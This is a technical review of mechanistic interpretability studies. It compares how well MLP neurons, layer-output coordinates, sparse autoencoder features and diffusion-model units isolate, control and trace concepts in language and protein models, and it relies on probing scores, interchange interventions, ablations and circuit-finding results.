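| Llama 1B | SAE features | 16,384 | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.85 |
| Llama 1B | Layer-output coordinates | 2,048 | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) | 0.92 |
| Llama 1B | MLP neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B | Diffusion-model units | 196,608 | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 0.92 |

Within each model, the raw vectors and all the encoders except the SAE have nearly the same dense score. Neurons therefore have a higher single-unit score because more of the information about a concept is concentrated in one neuron, not because neurons contain more information overall.

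A simple ratio shows how much more. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, so only the part above 0.5 counts. Dividing this part of the single-unit score by the same part of the dense score gives the share that the best unit retains. The paper does not contain this ratio, which is plain arithmetic on its averages. For the neurons of Llama 8B, it is

(0.82 − 0.5) / (0.94 − 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73 per cent.

| Units | Share retained, Llama 8B | Share retained, Llama 1B |
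|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 65% | 57% |
| Layer-output coordinates | 61% | 64% |
| MLP neurons | 73% | 67% |
| Diffusion-model units | 84% | 81% |

An SAE can fall behind neurons by losing information about a concept when it encodes the layer output, or by spreading that information over several features. Suppose the SAE for Llama 8B had lost nothing compared with the neurons, and its best feature still retained 65 per cent of the 0.44 above chance. Its single-unit AUC would then be 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.44, or about 0.79. Lost information therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.06 gap between the SAE and the neurons, and spreading accounts for the other 0.03. The same calculation for Llama 1B gives an AUC of 0.75, which again splits the gap (0.09) roughly in half.

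The SAE for Llama 8B isolates concepts slightly better than its input does, at 65 against 61 per cent, but the information it loses cancels this advantage. The SAE for Llama 1B isolates concepts less well than its input and also loses information.

The small advantage on 8B is uncertain, because rounding the AUCs to two decimals could account for nearly all of it. The SAE's dense score may also be too low, since a probe with 131,072 inputs overfits easily. If the SAE features held as much information as the layer output, the best one would retain only 59 per cent, and poor isolation would explain the whole gap to the neurons. But the SAE does lose some information. When Luo and colleagues replaced layer outputs in Llama 8B with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's error in predicting the next token (its loss) rose by 0.20. It rose by only 0.05 when they used vectors that the diffusion model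 had restored from an even mixture of activation and noise.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows a similar shortfall on artificial activations, where the correct features are known because the experimenters built each activation by summing directions they had chosen. Linear probes trained with labels on the raw vectors detected the 4,096 most frequent features with a mean F1 of 0.974. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Linear probes could therefore recover almost all of the information, but single SAE features captured less of it. The benchmark doesn't include neurons, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

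### How far "native disentanglement" goes

Luo and colleagues infer from the neurons' scores that "the LLM already exhibits some native disentanglement", meaning disentanglement without an additional encoder. The results for Llama 8B support this, since the interval for neurons lies entirely above those for layer outputs and SAE features, and the dense scores of neurons and layer outputs are equal.

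The evidence is weaker for Llama 1B because the intervals for neurons and layer outputs overlap, though this doesn't show that they are equally good. An interval of about ±0.03 around a mean over 113 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 between tasks, so much of the interval's width comes from some tasks being harder than others. All the methods were tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would remove this source of noise, but the paper reports only the separate intervals. For the same reason, the nearly identical intervals for the SAE and the layer output of Llama 8B don't show that those two are equally good.

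There are also more neurons than layer-output coordinates, and the best of a larger set tends to score higher. The paper does not estimate the size of this effect either, but one can do so by treating layer-output coordinates as random directions and assuming that their separation of the two classes follows a bell curve. In Llama 8B, the best of 14,336 such directions should separate the classes about 8 per cent more widely than the best of 4,096. This would raise the AUC from 0.77 to about 0.79, so the larger number of neurons explains less than half of their lead. In Llama 1B, going from 2,048 to 8,192 directions would also raise the AUC from 0.77 to about 0.79, which is what the neurons scored. Their lead in that model may therefore be due entirely to their larger number.

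Luo and colleagues see no noticeable relationship between the number of units and the score. They note that the diffusion model beat the SAE both in Llama 1B, where it had more units, and in Llama 8B, where it had fewer. This is good evidence that the number of units doesn't explain the diffusion model's lead. But because the comparison is between two different encoders, it doesn't show how the score changes when someone searches more units of the same kind.

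The comparison between neurons and SAE features has a different problem. It changes both the kind of unit and the point in the model. Testing whether an SAE improves on neurons would require an SAE trained on the neurons' activations, and the paper includes none. The paper does show that neither SAE improved on its own input. The layer output can't fully explain that, because the diffusion model started from the same vector and did much better.

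The comparison also uses only one SAE per model, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on these particular SAEs. SAEs can exceed the single-feature AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that reached 0.791 on the same 113 tasks with one feature, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five training runs. The activations were first whitened, which means they were rescaled to vary equally in all directions. Because the language model is different, this AUC is hard to compare with those for Llama, but it is higher than the 0.77 for raw layer outputs there. With five features, the AUC rose to 0.859, which again suggests that the SAEs often spread a concept over several features.

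The filter in the first step could also have hurt the SAE. In Llama 8B, it kept 12.5 per cent of the layer-output coordinates and 3.6 per cent of the neurons, but only 0.4 per cent of the SAE features. Luo and colleagues found the same averages without the filter, but they repeated the test only for neurons and layer outputs. The filter is still unlikely to be the main explanation, because many SAE features never fire on the texts for a given task and could not have scored best anyway. The SAE for Llama 1B was also even further behind, although the filter kept 3.1 per cent of its features. That is almost the same share as for the neurons of Llama 8B, where the filter did not lower the average.

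In Llama 8B, the SAE does slightly worse than the layer output, which Luo and colleagues describe as consistent with Kantamneni et al. 2025. The agreement is loose, because Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used many units at once. The closest match to their result is the dense comparison, 0.90 against 0.94. The best single coordinate is as good as the best SAE feature, which is a new and more surprising result.

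Because some of the 113 tasks have shortcuts such as text length, it helps to see the texts on which a selected unit is most active. The paper shows two examples of this for the diffusion model:

- The best unit for baseball players (AUC 0.99) was most active on texts about major-league baseball.
- The best unit for a task on contradictions between two sentences (AUC 0.74) was most active on texts in which a writer disagrees with someone, for instance with Henry Kissinger about the lesson of the Vietnam War. That is related to the concept in the task but not the same.

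The paper has no such examples for neurons, although Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on bigrams give a reason to want them.

### The same test on protein models

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, repeated the comparison on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences instead of text. They tested versions with 8 million and 650 million parameters. The concepts were 110 annotations of individual positions in proteins, taken from the Swiss-Prot protein database. Positive and negative examples came from the same proteins, so a unit could not score well just by telling proteins apart, which would be the counterpart of the text-length shortcut.

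| Units | Mean AUC, 8 million parameters | Mean AUC, 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Layer-output coordinates | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| MLP neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Diffusion-model units | 0.903 | 0.932 |

The diffusion model came first again, but neurons kept their lead over SAE features only in the small ESM-2 model. In the large one, they fell behind both SAE features and the layer output. In the Llama models, by contrast, the neurons' lead over the layer output was larger in the larger model. The intervals for neurons and SAE features overlap at both sizes of ESM-2, and Hinjos and Urcelay did not test this difference concept by concept.

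The neurons' advantage does not extend to every kind of concept. Luo et al. also searched for single units that track ten properties of whole proteins, such as how strongly a protein repels water. Because these properties vary by degree, the paper scores units by rank correlation instead of AUC. In the large model, SAE features reached 0.57 and neurons 0.37, with intervals well apart. In the small model, SAE features were slightly ahead, at 0.60 against 0.56.

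Hinjos and Urcelay did compare scores concept by concept for the diffusion model, and the results show that overlapping intervals can be misleading. In the small model, the intervals for diffusion units and neurons overlapped, but the diffusion unit was better on 92 of the 110 concepts.

They then tested whether the diffusion units held information that the SAE had lost. In the small model, a diffusion unit beat the best single SAE feature on 104 concepts, but a probe combining up to 20 SAE features caught up on 94 of them. In the large model, the probe caught up on 101 of 105 such concepts. For the concepts where it caught up, the SAE still had the information but had spread it over several features. This test is more direct than the ratio of average AUCs, and it indicates that nearly all of the SAE's deficit comes from failing to isolate concepts in single features. Nobody has reported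 the same test for neurons and SAE features in Llama, where the averages suggest that lost information matters too.

### Why SAEBench seems to show the opposite

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, appears to contradict the results for Llama. It scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, these SAEs beat neurons, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and layer-output coordinates on sparse probing and automated interpretability.

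The survey claims more about neurons than the benchmark supports. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues compare SAE features with MLP neurons only on automated interpretability. Their baselines for sparse probing are layer-output coordinates and principal components. The paper therefore provides no evidence that SAE features beat neurons at separating labelled concepts, and its neuron result is compatible with that of Luo and colleagues.

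SAEBench and Luo et al. disagree about layer outputs. In SAEBench, probing the layer-output coordinates of Gemma-2-2B directly gave an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. In Luo et al., the SAE did not beat the layer-output coordinates in either Llama model. Both studies took the layer output at a middle layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the difference, but almost everything else about the two tests differs.

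| | SAEBench | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | Llama 1B, Llama 8B |
| Tokens used | Average over the text | Last token only |
| Choice of the single unit | Largest difference in means | Best validation AUC among 512 candidates |
| Score | Accuracy | AUC |
| Tasks | 35, from five datasets | 113 |

Like max-pooling, averaging over the text picks up features that are inactive on the last token, and it probably helps SAE features more than layer-output coordinates. If a nursing feature fires on three words of a 128-token biography, its average is small but above zero, while on most biographies of people who aren't nurses it is exactly zero. A layer-output coordinate is rarely zero, since other concepts raise or lower it on every token, and averaging removes only some of this noise.

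SAEBench may put layer outputs at a further disadvantage by choosing the unit with the largest difference in means between classes. A few layer-output coordinates have extreme values, so they can easily show the largest difference even if they separate the classes poorly. Luo and colleagues use this difference only to shortlist 512 candidates, then choose the one with the highest validation AUC. Their check without the shortlist shows that 512 candidates are enough for raw units, but it doesn't show that a single candidate would be enough.

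The choice of score also matters, because accuracy favours units that switch on and off over units with graded values. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, a feature that fires on 60 per cent of the positives and none of the negatives has an accuracy of 80 per cent, the average of 60 and 100. Its AUC is also 0.80, since it ranks 60 per cent of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, which count half. A graded unit with the same AUC, whose values follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, has an accuracy of only about 72 per cent. By the same conversion, an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so the layer-output scores in the two studies, 0.65 and 0.77, are closer than they look.

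Some of the SAEs' lead in SAEBench may have little to do with the directions they learn. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder close to them, and trained the rest. With one feature per concept, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The scores match results from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B for which Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 for raw coordinates. If the numbers are comparable, more than half of the improvement over raw coordinates does not require a fully trained SAE. Full training made more of a difference with five features. The SAEs' lead over principal components in SAEBench also grew substantially between one feature and five, so single-unit tests do not show SAEs at their best.

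Finally, most SAEBench tasks involve classifying a whole text by subject or language. They cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in reviews, news topics, and natural and programming languages. The words in a text often reveal the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on the layer output of Pythia-1B reached 94 per cent accuracy, and still reached 84 per cent when the model's weights were random. The 113 tasks are more varied and include some that depend on logic or on facts about a named person.

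*Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. Its new SAE design beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but the same SAEs were only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

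## Changing one fact and leaving others alone: intervention tests of neurons and SAE features

Even a good AUC does not show how the model uses a unit. Suppose a unit is 1 on Japanese cities and 0 on all others, and 30% of the Asian cities in a dataset are Japanese. As a detector of Asian cities, the unit has an AUC of 0.65. The AUC is the same whether the model uses the unit to answer questions about countries, continents, both or neither. To find out which, one has to change the unit and see which answers change.

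### Swapping Toronto for Tokyo

An *interchange intervention* gives chosen units the values they take on a different prompt. To test whether some units carry a city's country, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the chosen units at the city's name.
2. Run it on "Toronto is a city in the country of", overwrite the same units at the word "Toronto" with the recorded values, and leave all other units alone.
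3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
4. Do the same with "Toronto is a city in the continent of", where the answer should not change.

| Question about Toronto | No swap | Country units from Tokyo | Continent units from Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Canada | Japan | Canada |
| Continent | North America | North America | Asia |

The test is demanding because it requires changing Toronto's country to Japan while keeping its continent as North America, a combination that is geographically impossible. Changing units that carry both facts would also move the city to Asia. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced this kind of test as a benchmark, with several attributes for each entity.

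### GPT-2 small: a tie well below the upper bound

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied the test to four public SAEs. One, from OpenAI, keeps only the k largest features. Another, by Joseph Bloom, has the standard design with a sparsity penalty. The other two, from Apollo Research, were also trained to keep the model's output the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and one of these was additionally trained to preserve the activations in later layers.

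The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's output at the city's name. GPT-2 small has 768 of them per layer, and the study did not test any MLP neurons.

To choose which units to swap, Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask. Each unit gets a number m, and its value during the intervention is a mixture of its values on the two prompts:

f = (1 − s)·f_base + s·f_source, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)).

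Training adjusts m for every unit so that the model gives the desired answers, and gradually lowers T, which pushes each s towards 0 (keep) or 1 (swap). The mask can include any number of units, so this tests whether some *set* of units separates country from continent. This test is much easier to pass than a 1-D probe.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a supervised method, provides the upper bound. It uses the same desired answers to learn a rotation of the layer output, then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Its results show what would be possible with axes made for the task.

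The score is the average of the accuracy on answers that should change and the accuracy on answers that should stay the same. The table shows scores for swapping the country; scores for swapping the continent were within five points of these. The last two columns give the share of city facts that the model still answered correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer output without any swap.

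| Units | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Facts kept, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions (DAS) | 94 | 94 | 100% | 100% |
| Layer-output coordinates | 71 | 73 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95% | 88% |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56% | 77% |
| Apollo SAE (output) | 54 | 44 | 67% | 83% |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 59 | 44 | 1% | 84% |

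The best SAE thus roughly equalled the raw coordinates, and the other three did worse. But a method can score about 70 without separating country from continent, because swapping *all* the units could score almost as high. When two cities share a continent, no swap changes the right answer to the continent question. Suppose half of the cities were in Europe and a quarter each in Asia and North America. Then 37.5 per cent of the pairs would share a continent. Swapping all the units would change the country every time and get the continent right for those 37.5 per cent, for a score of about 69.

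At layer 1, the country mask swapped 89 per cent of the raw coordinates. This changed the country in 96 per cent of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46 per cent. The OpenAI SAE scored similarly, at 95 and 51 per cent respectively. Both sets of units probably failed to separate the two facts, so their similar scores are little evidence of which is better.

Some of the SAEs also damaged the model before any swap. If an SAE reproduced its input perfectly, swapping nothing would score at least 50, so scores in the forties point to reconstruction errors or a badly trained mask. More damage did not consistently mean a lower score, though. At layer 1, the last SAE in the table erased nearly all city knowledge and still scored 59.

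The DAS result suggests that country and continent lie in separate directions that are not aligned with the axes. The result may be somewhat inflated, because only 40 cities were left after filtering for single-token cities that GPT-2 small answered correctly about, and the same cities appear in training and test pairs. A rotation of 768 coordinates has plenty of parameters to fit 40 particular cities.

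### MIB: more models, more tasks, the same kind of "neuron"

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison on a larger scale. The relevant half of the benchmark starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to reach its answer, then tests whether swapping some units has the same effect as changing one variable in the hypothesised procedure.

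For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first determines the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct answer is D in a first question with options A to D, and X in a second question with options W to Z. If the units swapped in from the second question carry the position, the model should answer the first question with B, its second option. If they carry the letter, it should answer X.

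Another hypothesis is that models add numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If so, copying the carry value (zero) from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

The remaining tasks concern the country, continent and language of a city, and the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For the last of these, which used GPT-2 small, the benchmark has no SAE results. The SAE comparisons cover Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs for the layer outputs of both. As in the GPT-2 study, a learned mask selected the coordinates or SAE features, and DAS provided the supervised comparison. Here are the results for Llama, as the percentage of interventions with the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

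| Variable | DAS | Layer-output coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Position of the correct option (science questions) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the correct option (science questions) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
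| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Sixteen combinations of model, task and variable have results for both coordinates and SAE features. Averaged over layers, the coordinates did better in all 16, though sometimes by only one point. At the best layer, they did better in 13. The low scores for the carry, which were at chance in Gemma, may simply mean that the models don't use a carry when they add.

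The mask could swap every SAE feature, so a perfect SAE should have been able to match a swap of the entire vector. Even at its best layer, the SAE fell short of the whole-vector swap for both multiple-choice variables in the table. One possible cause is information that the SAE's features miss. Mueller and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after each intervention to avoid damaging the model, but this error comes from the original prompt, so any information the SAE missed stays unchanged and continues to favor the original answer. Another possible cause is that a mask over many thousands of features is harder to train than one over a few thousand coordinates, and the team did not tune the settings exhaustively.

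These results do not require one unit per variable. The masks had no penalty on their size, and for city attributes DAS used an eighth of the layer output's dimensions, or 512 dimensions in Llama. In the benchmark, sets of coordinates were easier to separate than sets of SAE features, but every coordinate could still be highly polysemantic.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a newer method without labels that divides the space of activations into regions with their own local directions, and selects among these with the same kind of mask. On the multiple-choice and city tasks, it did better than the benchmark's unsupervised baselines, including SAEs, and was often competitive with the supervised methods. So the SAEs' poor results are not a limit on what one can find without labels.

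### What this means for MLP neurons

The abstract of *MIB* states that SAE features are "not better than neurons", but this result isn't about MLP neurons. A footnote defines a neuron as one dimension of any hidden vector, with or without a nonlinearity before it. The tests of causal variables use layer outputs and, for indirect objects, the outputs of attention heads. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on the benchmark, repeats the definition. The competition's one entry on causal variables improved on the baselines with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections, so it didn't test MLP neurons either.

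SAE features' failure to beat the axes of the layer output doesn't imply that they would also fail to beat MLP neurons. They plausibly would, since the layer output's axes are mostly arbitrary and MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, should be even harder to beat. But if earlier layers have already written "Canada" into the residual stream, swapping every neuron in one MLP leaves it there, while swapping the layer output replaces it. A fair test would have to swap neurons in many layers at once, or pick a fact that a single MLP supplies. Arora and colleagues intervene on MLP neurons to trace a model's computation, but neither of the two studies above intervenes on them.

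### Removing facts: evidence for SAE features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, did compare SAE features with MLP neurons, in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and the features won clearly. Their data are simple facts, such as that the official language of the Republic of Ingushetia is Russian. Instead of swapping values between prompts, they set units to zero (ablation) and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer:

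ΔProb = (p_before − p_after) / p_before.

If the probability of "Russian" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, ΔProb is 0.75.

The SAE features came from the residual stream after attention, the MLP activations, and the layer output. They were compared with "knowledge neurons", which are MLP neurons that an attribution method had selected for their estimated effect on the correct answer. Removing the strongly active layer-output features gave a ΔProb of about 0.85. Features from the MLP activations were about a tenth lower, and the neurons reached only about 0.45. When a single unit was removed, the best kind of feature had a ΔProb of about 0.6, three times that of a neuron.

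The comparison between neurons and features from MLP activations is the most relevant, because both come from the same part of the layer. However, it is unclear exactly which activations the features come from. The paper uses pretrained SAEs from Gemma Scope, whose MLP SAEs take the MLP output as input, but it describes their input as having 9,216 entries, which is the number of MLP neurons per layer in Gemma-2-2B.

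A more serious problem is that the two ablations differ. Chen and colleagues removed a neuron by setting it to zero and leaving the rest of the layer alone. They removed a feature by encoding the activations, setting the feature to zero, and replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error. ΔProb for features therefore includes any harm from the reconstruction itself. This harm can be large. In the GPT-2 study, reconstructing layer 1 with Bloom's SAE made the model lose almost half of its city facts with no feature removed. Chen and colleagues do not report ΔProb after reconstruction alone, which would show how much of the features' lead comes from removing the features.

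A high ΔProb also doesn't show that a unit holds one fact rather than hundreds, because an intervention that makes the model forget everything has a ΔProb close to 1.

A second experiment in the paper addresses this. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private details, such as phone numbers, then tried to erase them by changing weights in the MLPs. Their four results, in approximate numbers, all favour features:

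| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Erased detail no longer given | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Still not given when the question is rephrased | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative rise in perplexity (error in predicting text) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This avoids the reconstruction problem, because the edited model runs without an SAE. The third row is also the study's closest test of changing one fact and leaving others alone, and the gap there is very large. But the two methods edited the weights at different levels of detail. For each selected neuron, the team deleted its entire column of the down-projection, which removes everything the neuron contributes to the residual stream. The feature method is designed to delete only individual weights where a feature has a strong influence. This finer editing could explain some of the difference in side effects,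 and the team did not try it on neurons.

The result still matters because a neuron that took part in only one fact could lose its whole column without harming unrelated answers. Only a fifth of those answers survived, which suggests that the selected neurons were involved in much else. This is the best evidence in these studies that MLP neurons are a poor tool for changing single facts.

### Good detectors, poor controls

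Changing SAE features also has side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B correlate with four known properties of artificial sentences: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features were informative about only one property, but each property was usually split across many features, and a probe needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. The raw layer vector, which the paper labels "Neuron", separated the properties less well.

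SAE features beat layer-output coordinates when measured by correlation, while in *MIB* the coordinates did better under intervention. The studies tested different concepts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they raise the question of whether the features that looked clean by correlation could be controlled separately.

To find out, the team took the feature that correlated best with each value of a property, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every value had changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) The reconstruction error was added back, so it could not cause the changes. Two ratios summarise the outcome:

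- *Selectivity* divides a feature's effect on its own target by the sum of its effects on the values of other properties.
- *Independence* divides the effect on a target from its own feature by the sum of the effects on it from the features for other properties.

Below 1, the unwanted effects add up to more than the wanted one. These are the averages for three SAE designs when the properties were only weakly correlated in the SAEs' training data:

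| SAE design | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| k largest features | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between sentence pairs | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

All the averages are below 1, but they make each side effect look larger than it is, because the unwanted effects are summed over many values. Changing positive sentiment, for example, can disturb eight values of other properties (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas), so a selectivity of 0.25 means the typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. This is still far from independent control. A few features did much better than average, but in Gemma none of these designs produced a feature with a selectivity above 1.

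The side effects occur because steering a single feature changes several properties, not because features interfere with one another. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Five times the normal maximum is extreme, so some of the side effects may come from activations that the model never produces on its own. Interchange interventions avoid this by using values from real prompts. We should also expect detection and control to differ because an SAE feature uses different weights for each. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, while its decoder direction determines what changes when someone turns it up. A feature can respond only to positive sentiment and still have a decoder direction that later layers also use for tense.

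The same is true of an MLP neuron and its column of the down-projection, so the high single-neuron AUCs in Luo et al. can't show that changing those neurons would change only one concept. The steering experiment did not include neurons or layer-output coordinates, so it doesn't show whether their side effects would be larger or smaller than those of SAE features.

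## Arora et al. 2026: tracing a model's computation through neurons

Arora and colleagues studied how many neurons a model needs to carry out a simple task. In earlier tests of this kind, a few SAE features could explain behaviour that took far more of what those tests counted as neurons. After the team changed which neurons it measured and how it selected them, about 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed.

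### The task and the two scores

The task is subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to prefer the verb form that fits the subject. It comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced the test with SAE features. The sentences come in pairs that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, and follow four templates:

| Template | Sentence and verb | Paired sentence and verb |
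|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents **are** | The parent **is** |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers **like** | The athlete that the manager **likes** |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like **does** | The athletes that the managers like **do** |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars **have** | The secretary near the cars **has** |

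In the last two, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so the model can't just go by the nearest noun.

A *circuit* is a small part of a model that is responsible for some behaviour. Here it is a set of units, each of which is one neuron at one token, because a neuron may matter at the subject but not at the verb. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million units.

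To score a circuit, Arora and colleagues measure m, the model's raw score (logit) for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then replace the activations of some units with their averages over a dataset and measure m again:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with no unit intact) / (m of the full model − m with no unit intact)

completeness = (m with everything but the circuit intact − m with no unit intact) / (m of the full model − m with no unit intact)

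Suppose the full model's score for "are" is 5 higher than its score for "is", and this gap falls to 1 when all units are set to their averages. If the gap is 4.6 when only the units outside the circuit are set to their averages, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the gap is 1.4 when only the units in the circuit are set to their averages, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

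The second score is necessary because a model can have backup neurons. If either of two groups of neurons could do the whole task alone, each would have a faithfulness of 1. But averaging out one group would change nothing, so its completeness would also be 1.

The test averages out only units of the type being tested. When these are MLP neurons, attention still works normally, so the test doesn't require the neurons to account for how information gets from the subject to the verb.

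### Neurons instead of MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits with the same scores made of MLP outputs, which earlier circuit studies had treated as neurons.

Arora et al. attribute this difference to the neurons' privileged basis. A large difference is also plausible because a neuron's column vᵢ in the down-projection usually has non-zero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates. A neuron circuit can include an important neuron as one unit, but a circuit of output coordinates would need most of the 4,096 to preserve that neuron's contribution.

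The most important output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers, where the model is about to produce the verb. The most important neurons were spread more evenly across the layers, so a neuron circuit is more useful for studying the intermediate steps.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

The most direct way to test how much each unit affects m is to swap in its value from the paired sentence, one unit at a time, and measure the change in m. With 2.3 million units, this would take 2.3 million runs per sentence. A faster method estimates the effects using the gradient, the rate at which m changes when a unit's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all units, and multiplying each gradient by the difference between the unit's values on the two sentences gives the unit's estimated effect.

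This works badly if the effect isn't proportional to the change. Suppose a unit is 0 on the paired sentence and 10 on the original, and m rises one-for-one with the unit until the unit reaches 6.5, then stays flat. The true effect is 6.5, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 10 is zero.

*Integrated gradients* takes the gradient at several points between the two values and averages the results. In this example, the gradient is 1 at six of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.6 and the estimated effect is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Arora et al. used ten steps, each with its own backward pass, which makes the method slow. It can also still be noisy in deep models. With this method, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits built from SAE features.

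The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, short for relevance patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the method, which Arora and colleagues developed at about the same time. It needs only one backward pass, because it simplifies the model before computing the gradients:

1. Run the model normally on the sentence.
2. Treat several of the computed values as constants: the attention weights, the rescaling factors, and the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in each neuron's SiLU.
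3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two inputs, as it does in every gated neuron.
4. Compute the gradients, and multiply each by the difference between the unit's values on the two sentences.

The halving prevents double counting, as in the neuron from the first section, where wᵢ·x = 4 and uᵢ·x = 2. Its activation is 0.98 × 4 × 2 ≈ 7.9. With 0.98 held constant, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 4 × (0.98 × 2) ≈ 7.9 for the first and 2 × (0.98 × 4) ≈ 7.9 for the second, which add up to twice the activation. Without the halving, the total would double again at every MLP on the way back through the model.

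Arora et al. use the simplified model only to rank the units. They measure faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a bad approximation would produce a worse circuit rather than inflate the scores.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP's estimates against the effects of actual swaps, on sentences where the model has to find the indirect object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from a single ordinary gradient. This test covered whole MLP outputs, not single neurons. But when Arora and colleagues tried RelP on *MIB*, where the units are attention heads and entire MLPs, it got the same average score as a method based on ordinary gradients.

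RelP clearly improved the results for single neurons, though, with both scores becoming nearly perfect at around 200 neurons. It helped SAEs on the MLP output only slightly and did not help SAEs on the layer output.

RelP alone was probably not enough to close the gap between neurons and SAE features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran the agreement test in the small model Pythia-70M, where about 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. They followed the setup of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose "neurons" are, according to Arora and colleagues, MLP outputs. That choice of units would explain why the gap remained. But Pythia-70M is also a far smaller model, and its MLPs have no gates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of units.

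### How even the comparison was

The SAEs for Llama come from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each has eight times as many features as its input has dimensions. The most informative comparison is between the neurons and the SAE on the MLP output, because that output consists only of the neurons' contributions. This avoids a problem in Luo et al., where the neurons and the SAE came from different points in the model.

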